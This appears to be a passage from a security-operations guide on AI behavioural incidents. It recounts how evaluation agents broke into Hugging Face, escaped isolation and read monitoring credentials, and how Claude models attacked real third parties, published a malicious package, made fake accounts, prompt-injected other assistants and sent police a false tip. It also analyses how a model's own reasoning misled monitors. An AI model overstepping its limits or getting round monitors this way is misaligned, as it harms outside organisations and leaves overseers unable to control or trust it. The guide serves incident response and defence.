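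Hugging Face could tell from the speed and pattern of the actions that an autonomous agent system was at work, apparently one built for security research, but not which model ran it. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an open model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong because the developer itself had switched off the safeguards for a test. The logs of commands and stolen passwords also could not show that the agents were trying to cheat in an exam.

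This uncertainty did not weaken the response, because closing the flaws and replacing the credentials would have been right whether the intruder was a criminal gang, a government or a runaway test. The same event was a behavioral incident for OpenAI and an intrusion for Hugging Face, so an organization that has been broken into should classify what happened to its systems and leave motive open.

When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyze the attack logs, their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and finished the work in hours when it would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A SOC that plans to use AI for investigations should find out beforehand whether its usual model will analyze malicious code.

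### July 16 to 20: two investigations of one incident

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, as a customer normally would. But the disclosure described an autonomous agent system that seemed to come from security research, and OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on hacking tests that week. OpenAI might have connected the breach to its tests three days sooner if it had searched its outbound traffic for Hugging Face's address. Few companies would have thought to do this search in July 2026, but any company that runs agents with network access now has reason to do it whenever a supplier reports an attack by agents.

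Meanwhile, the agents kept working inside OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of identities linked to Artifactory, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took control of a host machine and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Some agents that day ran on a different model and got administrator access using material left by earlier agents, so the danger continued after the first runs ended.

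On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' saved files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. By comparing these details, the companies established within a day that the agents were linked to the breach, which neither could have proved alone. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

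### What kind of failure it was

OpenAI first called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its late August technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explained that it had at first understood the event mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the event was driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones at odds with what the developer intended, on hard tasks.

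Many security practitioners blame OpenAI's response. Jake Williams of the security advisory firm IANS argues in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's security team knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory and still did not add monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Whether it was negligence in the legal sense is debatable, but the facts support his criticism. The July 5 responders may not have known about the message board, but they revoked agents' credentials, so they knew agents were involved.

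Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks OpenAI has mistaken a deep problem for a mostly routine one. On this view, better triage would have prevented one break-in but left a model that still treats other people's systems as a means to a score. Over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, which is hard to attribute to a few odd runs. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

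OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they escaped through flaws that were unknown at the time. When OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another within days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. This weakens the argument, made by others, that isolation matters most because agents with no path to the internet could not have attacked anybody.

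Failures of alignment probably best explain why the agents attacked, and failures of isolation why they were able to. For a SOC, the response to alerts deserves the most attention. A customer can't retrain a vendor's model or count on perfect isolation, but it can decide what its on-call staff do with an alert. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, and a pause then would have caused little disruption.

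IANS recommends setting thresholds in advance for when an agent's unexpected behavior, such as scanning, unauthorized access or attempts to bypass controls, becomes an incident. The May sighting and the June alert would both have qualified as incidents. In a hacking test, however, an alert for all scanning would go off constantly, so the threshold should depend on whether the agent has left its assigned target.

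### The new response times

In August OpenAI promised to extend its monitoring of models' reasoning across training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. Its plan includes escalation triggers, a list of the teams that must take part, and rules on who may stop a run or approve a restart.

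The most valuable change is that a severe alert now stops the work by default, unless somebody can explain it. In June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If a similar rule had covered the July 19 alert, the work would have paused by about 12:35 UTC, two hours before the agents read the secrets. Thirty minutes is still slow for some steps. On July 11, a Hugging Face server's credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after the first leak from that server.

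OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve the monitors. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehavior the monitors' designers had not seen.

OpenAI has reported progress on several of these promises. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published on October 23, describes offline environments for training and the resumption of frontier training. When OpenAI had its own models attack the new barriers, they still found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate across isolated tasks. OpenAI is better off finding these weaknesses in a deliberate exercise, but they are a reason to keep watching for improvised message boards. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room,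 a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page.

EconoTimes reports that by November 18, monitoring covered all internal uses that involve tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These claims all come from OpenAI's own statements. The 35 seconds start only when someone orders a halt, and on June 27 the staff who best understood the alert decided not to order one.

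## Searching old transcripts for misbehavior nobody noticed

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, beginning in April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organizations it was able to reach by the end of July had noticed.

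In a retrospective search, analysts start from one known incident and look through old records for others. SOCs do something similar after a breach when they search months of logs for an address the intruder used. Transcripts are harder to search because misbehavior has no fixed address or file name, and much of it looks like ordinary work.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic ended up searching several times, because the first search missed some of the relevant transcripts.

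| Search | What it covered | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet | An AI agent looked through the transcripts | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | Transcripts with internet access that the July search had missed | A further scan | A fourth incident, from January |
| Wider search, first stage | About 481 million transcripts | A filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses | 9.2 million transcripts passed on |
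| Wider search, second stage | Those 9.2 million | Claude reviewed them | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

The 481 million transcripts came from Anthropic's security researchers, evaluations and training environments, and from the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). They did not come from a sweep of customers' conversations.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

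In the most serious case, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. When an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, the model searched for it and broke into an unrelated system. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit the task eight times, but the quit command didn't work, and it attacked a third party's machine instead. An alert for repeated failed attempts to quit would have been easy to write and would not have required judging the model's intentions.

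Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before July, the company watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad runs.

### What the searches could have missed

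The July search left out the January transcript because nobody had identified that test as one with internet access. Anthropic found the missing set of transcripts only while assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator. If each session's record had shown whether the session reached a public address, a simple database query could have selected the transcripts to search.

Filtering for internet access made sense given the incident that prompted the wider search, but that filter can't detect an agent that deleted files inside its own test environment or lied to a user. A company that searches its records after an incident should list the kinds of misbehavior its filter would miss, or a clean result will seem to rule those out too.

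Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the wider search worked, but four out of four is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that catches only about half of such cases (any rate above 47%). The people who designed the filter also knew what those four incidents looked like. A better check is to plant altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. It would have to find 29 out of 29 to support a claim, at the same confidence, that it catches at least 90%.

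False alarms limit the second stage. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to read 9,200 harmless ones, many of them hundreds of actions long.

### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One of these, the offline monitor, reads transcripts after the event, using Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and unusual recklessness and a second filter to check the results. On the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it was using was a simulation, and the monitor classified the activity as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

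| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions; probably missed | About 50% of actions during the attack | Caught |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% of actions | — | Missed |
| Auto mode, which can block an action before it runs | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |

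Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not work in every case. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm it was doing and written about it. An organization could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review any session that either pass flags. This would double the cost and add false alarms, but it would help find sessions whose actions look bad and whose reasoning makes them sound fine, which analysts should read first.

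How a team combines flags also affects which sessions get reviewed. The Mythos 5 session had 1,881 actions, so if the monitor scored all of them, 1% would be about 19 flags. A rule that sent any session with a flag to a person would have caught it. In hacking tests, where nearly every session contains something alarming, the same rule would probably send analysts more sessions than they could review. It could work well for a customer service agent that should almost never trigger a flag.

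Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a way to make monitors harder to mislead. Researchers showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 incident to fresh copies of the same model, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence that way after only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognize the evidence but rarely did so once it had a long record of its own work in context. A monitor that reads the whole session sees the same misleading account, so it makes sense to add a second monitor that judges individual results without it. The second monitor can't replace the first, because it would miss harm that emerges only from a series of reasonable-looking steps.

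It also helps to ask monitors narrower questions. A monitor's judgment of whether an action was acceptable depends on its understanding of the situation, which may have come from the model under review. Reviewers can use a network log to confirm the answer to a narrower question, such as whether the session sent data to a public address. In its August guidance, Anthropic tells outside evaluators to give the monitor the scope of the exercise so that it doesn't have to infer it from the transcript.

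Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake as the monitor. In their July report, they called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. By September, they had decided that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that conclusion and that they should not have made such strong claims about its beliefs based only on what it said. The July classification was reasonable for a first week, but a ticket should mark such a judgment as provisional and list the evidence for it.

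### Replay as a way to find causes

To find out what caused a harmful action, investigators can restart the model partway through the transcript, change one fact, and let it continue many times. They compare how often the model takes the action with and without the change. In longer replays, another model simulates the tool results so nothing reaches a real system.

Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident to find out why the model went ahead after writing that its target was a real company.

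| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A domain record showing a business that was years old | About 67% |
| A banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The original prompt did not list which systems were in scope, so clearer instructions might well have prevented this incident.

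The same remedy would have been less reliable for Mythos 5. Adding stronger evidence of a real system just before the model committed to the PyPI plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With that evidence, it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, much as before. Adding one line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

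Reminders of the task's limits also worked better when they were recent. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Jason Lemkin's eleven warnings to Replit's agent may have lost their effect in a similar way. An analyst who types "stop" into a misbehaving agent's session therefore still needs to revoke the agent's access to contain it, even if it stops at first.

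Replay can also show that a good outcome was lucky. The internal research model ended its own attack after recognizing a real company's name, which Anthropic found somewhat encouraging in July because the model was the newest of the three. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. However, when it had a working command to end the task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

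A SOC needs few replays to detect effects as large as the banner's. By the formula for comparing two versions of a model, it takes about 15 replays of each kind to distinguish a rate of 69% from one of 23%, and about 360 of each to distinguish 69% from 59%.

#### The same test on other models

Anthropic also built simulated versions of these situations and ran several models through them from the start. In 150 runs of an exercise that no model could solve within its limits, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate set of tasks outside cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

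Newer models mostly did better, but not in every case. In a replay of the moment when the research model turned to its target's neighbors, Opus 5 backed off less often than the research model had. A company that plans to change models after an incident should replay its own incident on the replacement instead of relying on the vendor's general results.

In a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat at attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that flawed training contributes to such behavior, as it seems to have done at OpenAI.

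Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but its choice between two versions of the model probably contributed. One version had been trained with tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't finish. Anthropic released the other because staff found it much more usable and its safety results were only slightly worse. The company now calls removing those tasks a mistake. As with GPT-4o in April 2025, tests before release missed a fault in a version that people preferred.

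### Telling the model that its target was real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that July. Its *Incident Report* says its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28, during a routine hacking test. The test ran with internet access on and some safety filters off. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, starting on July 25. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

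Ordinary network monitoring raised this alarm within about three days, while the oldest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic has acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly. For a SOC that already watches outbound traffic, monitoring its agents' machines too is probably the easiest improvement.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. It submitted the code, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

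Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to submit the code. They edited the summary that replaces the earlier conversation in a long session, adding up to 16 statements that suggested or said outright that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. With about four of these statements added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16. After they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

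These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear line stopped the PyPI upload. The most likely explanation is where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the most recent tool result and followed the model for a few turns, while the institute put its edits in a summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. The institute also notes that operators would usually give such limits in the system prompt or the user's instructions. The two teams also replayed different attacks, so this explanation is only a good guess.

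Six of the seven models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. Asking a suspect agent whether it would do something harmful is therefore a weak test, and so is a probe set made up only of questions. Probes that test whether a model respects limits also need to run long enough for the model to get into difficulty.

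In the study, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human maintainer who uses Claude would have the same file. When a model cites evidence for a convenient belief, the analyst reading the transcript should check whether that evidence would look any different if the belief were false.

### The limits of replay

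Replays begin with the model's earlier misbehavior in the transcript, which may make further misbehavior more likely. When researchers test a different model this way, it has to continue from actions it might never have taken. Anthropic's comparisons at the key moments also mostly covered a single turn.

A harder problem is that replays are simulations, and models can notice this. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulations, every model that did serious harm had first concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognized the simulation too often. They also suspect that Opus 5.5 did better partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test. Replay may therefore become less informative as models improve.

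The rates from simulated exercises don't predict how often a model will misbehave once deployed. In Anthropic's exercises, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often real users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits. Differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates.

Customers are also limited in practice because they need the same model snapshot, the full text the model received, and a way to simulate their tools. Vendors often show them only a summary of the model's reasoning. Customers can still change a retrieved document, a line of the system prompt, or a tool's error message, which are the causes they are best able to fix.

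### A false tip to the police

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further cases from its evaluations and internal use, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, so they don't contradict its September result, but they show how much a search for severe cases can leave out.

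The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, during a test that involved inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a site about unsolved murders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) identifies the site as PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description.

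Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A list of forbidden actions will nearly always have such a gap. Letting the test agent read pages but blocking it from sending data would have been safer, because the block would also have covered actions nobody had thought of.

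The police site's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* says Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the submission. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

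A SOC should record when an event happened, when someone found it and when the affected party was told. The team needs better monitoring if discovery was slow, and faster decisions if notification was slow after that. In this case, someone could have noticed the form within a day by using a daily list of the outside sites that test agents had sent data to.

### What to log, and how long to keep it

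All of these searches and replays required stored transcripts. CoSAI's framework recommends logging prompts, the model's activity, its tool use and changes to its memory. The 2026 cases suggest that this list should be more specific.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The complete text sent to the model, including the system prompt, retrieved documents and any summary of earlier conversation | Replaying the session from any point |
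| The model's answers, and its reasoning if the vendor supplies it | Comparing what the model said with what it did |
| Tool calls and results, with a separate copy from the system that carried them out | Checking a transcript that may be incomplete or altered |
| Changes to memory | Finding out when a false belief or bad instruction entered |
| Network access, and the outside addresses contacted | Selecting sessions to search without reading them all |
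| Model snapshot, settings, account and credential used | Grouping incidents by version or permission |
| Session number and time in UTC | Matching the transcript with other logs |

Privacy rules often require companies to delete such records quickly. Under a 30-day limit, for example, Anthropic's July search would have reached back only to late June and missed the break-ins from April. The January transcript would have been deleted months before August, and the record of the false police tip about seven weeks before the police heard of it.

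Anthropic could keep its evaluation transcripts with little risk to anyone's privacy, because they came from tests. A company's customer service logs contain names, complaints and sometimes medical details, and keeping them for a year exposes every customer to investigate a few incidents. Agents' transcripts can also contain passwords, so a large archive would be valuable to a thief.

As a reasonable compromise, a company could delete the full text of ordinary conversations after 30 days but keep the times, model versions, tool names and outside addresses for a year. Those brief records would have been enough for the first stage of Anthropic's wider search, which looked only for signs of internet access. The second stage and a replay would have needed more, because brief records would show that an old session had reached a public address but not what the agent did there. Even brief records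 need protection, since a web address alone can reveal that someone was reading about a disease.

Security teams should keep transcripts longer for sessions in which an agent can change or delete data than for chats, because those sessions can do more damage and usually contain less about customers. The logging system should remove passwords and access tokens before it stores anything. It can keep a one-way hash of each, which would let investigators match a stolen token without having a copy of it.

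The first analyst to open a ticket also needs a way to suspend deletion for the sessions involved. If that requires the legal team's approval, the organization should arrange it in advance, because if someone complains about a conversation from four weeks ago, the transcript may be deleted within a day or two.

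## Who must be told, and what can usefully be shared

Once a team has confirmed a behavioral incident and saved its records, it must decide whom to tell. The law requires a report in only a few situations, most of which involve serious harm, lost personal data or a failure at a financial company. Other reports are voluntary, but the model's vendor and its other customers could often use the information.

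Companies that develop AI have different legal duties from organizations that use it. Most SOCs work for organizations that use it, but they should know the developers' duties too, because a user's discovery of an incident can start the developer's reporting deadline.

### What developers must report

The table gives the main duties on developers as of December 2026. All of them can cover harm that no attacker caused.

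| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice, probably from December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
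| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developer of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a hiring assistant on a rented model could be a provider even if it has never trained a model.

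The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes any "malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance, summarized by the law firm Hunton, gives unexpected behaviors and large drops in accuracy as examples of malfunctions. DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined, so a company can't easily tell when harm from a chatbot's bad advice becomes "serious".

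The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for Article 73, which has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that define a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to until December 2027. A company should get legal advice before relying on that reading.

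Under Article 73, the 15 days for reporting can start when the deployer, the organization using the system, learns of the incident. A SOC that leaves a complaint in its queue for ten days could leave the provider only five, although the provider may send an incomplete report first. While investigating, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause until it has told the authorities. This shouldn't stop anyone from switching off a harmful system, but it is another reason to copy the prompt, settings and logs before changing them.

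#### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. A code of practice under the Act, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

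The code expressly covers harm to mental health, so if a flattering model made a user's delusions much worse, its developer might have to report that within 15 days. The code also asks developers to include relevant patterns in their reports, such as near misses, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

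#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control over a model resulting in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

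Neither kind needs an attacker, but the threshold is very high. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would probably count only if the way they evaded controls showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act largely follows California's law but has a shorter deadline.

### What organizations that use models must report

Organizations that use models have duties mainly under older laws, which apply whether the cause was an AI, an employee or a broken disk.

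| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Does harm without an attacker count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in EU and UK versions | Organization that decides how personal data is used | Loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Yes, accidents count |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in the EU | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | A major incident affecting IT systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Yes |
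| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Deployer of a high-risk system | A serious incident | Immediately, to the provider first | Yes |

An agent that deletes customer records can cause a personal data breach even if the records are later recovered, because European regulators count a temporary loss of access as a breach. If the GDPR had covered the records at PocketOS, the company would have had to tell its car rental customers without undue delay, and they would probably have had to decide whether to notify the regulator. A software supplier's SOC should therefore have emergency contacts for the supplier's customers.

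The DORA form suits incidents with an uncertain cause because the root causes it lists include process failures, system malfunctions and human error as well as malicious actions. The European Union's *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents* (2025) also lets a company reclassify a major incident as non-major, so an early report doesn't have to be right about everything.

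Several deadlines can run at once. Suppose a European bank learns at 6 p.m. on Tuesday that its agent has deleted customer records, and the incident is serious enough that it must be reported under both laws. The bank must notify its financial regulator by 6 p.m. on Wednesday at the latest, and the data protection authority by 6 p.m. on Friday. Deadlines can be shorter in other countries. Australian operators of critical infrastructure have 12 hours to report a critical incident, according to CSIS's *Select List of Global Cyber Incidents Reporting Requirements*. The SOC should record when it first had good reason to believe that harm had occurred, since a later dispute about the deadline may depend on that time.

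Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required companies that sell software to give warning within 24 hours if a product has an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affects its security, according to Taylor Wessing. An assistant that only flatters its users would not trigger this requirement.

Most behavioral incidents, including flattery and false promises, will not trigger any of these duties, but the team should still tell people who need to know. For example, Anthropic should have called the Philadelphia police promptly about Claude's false murder tip, whether or not a law required it. If an agent has entered another organization's systems, the team should contact that organization the same day.

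### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The first major test of the EU's rules concerns AI developers' own testing. In October 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins by their agents. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

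On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organizations. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

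Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing. The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code of practice also covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", though a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

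The exemption seems strongest for the unreleased research model behind most of OpenAI's agents. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, which the companies also offer to customers. It is unlikely to help an organization that uses agents in its business much, even if the organization calls the project a pilot. The exemption applies only to the AI Act, so a test that exposes real customers' data can still breach the GDPR.

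### Why ordinary indicators don't describe a behavior

Security teams share much of their threat intelligence as indicators of compromise, such as the address of an attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file (a short code calculated from the file's contents). Another company can load these indicators into its SIEM and get an alert if one appears in its logs.

Indicators would not have helped anyone detect GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. The answers came from OpenAI's usual servers, customers had no copy of the model to hash, and the wording was different each time. Indicators are more useful when an agent acts on outside systems, and they helped Hugging Face and OpenAI link their investigations.

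Analysts also share descriptions of attackers' methods, which they call tactics, techniques and procedures. CoSAI recommends sharing these in anonymized form after an incident. A record of a model's behavior would be similar, but it would need to describe the conditions under which the behavior occurs instead of an attacker's goals.

### A record that another team could use

The table sets out the fields such a record needs, with entries for the GPT-4o incident.

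| Field | What to enter | Example from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and snapshot | Exact version, host, and whether the application used an alias | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, as updated on April 24–25 |
| Configuration | System prompt, settings, memory, tools and retrieved documents | ChatGPT's standard prompt; memory on or off |
| Triggering conditions | What the input or situation has to include | A user describes a plan, belief or grievance |
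| Observed behavior | What the model did, without guessing its motives | Praises bad plans and endorses false beliefs |
| Rate | Number of bad answers, total answers, and the earlier rate | Not published |
| Reproduction steps | Prompts, number of runs and grading rule | Send a bad business plan in 50 new sessions; count the answers that recommend investing |
| Mitigation | What the team changed, and how much it helped | A new system prompt reduced the harm; a rollback ended it |

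The record should also include the dates in UTC and whether the team has ruled out an attacker, with "unknown" as an allowed answer.

A reported rate needs to include the number of bad answers and the number of runs, because a percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. Three bad answers in 50 runs and 60 in 1,000 are both 6%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 17% for the first and 5% to 8% for the second. Negative results are worth sharing too. A company that finds no bad answers in 300 independent runs has good evidence that the rate in its own setup is below about 1%. If that company uses a different cloud host, its result also helps others check for a serving fault.

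Many companies will not want to share their full system prompt or a customer's conversation. They can remove parts of the prompt until the behavior stops, as xAI did with Grok, and share the shortest version that still produces it. Before sharing it, they should replace real names and details with invented ones and check that the behavior still occurs. The shorter prompt protects customers and is easier for other teams to use because it doesn't depend on one company's documents.

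Some triggers would also help attackers. If a harmless-looking phrase makes an agent ignore its limits, the team should send the exact phrase only to the vendor until there is a fix. It can still warn others about the general conditions and recommend a mitigation.

### Where to send it

No single channel reaches everyone who could use the record.

| Channel | Who sees the report | Fit for behavioral incidents |
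|---|---|---|
| The model's vendor | The vendor's staff | Good; only the vendor can repair its own layers |
| Sector sharing group | Members in the same industry | Good for quick warnings, if the group accepts them |
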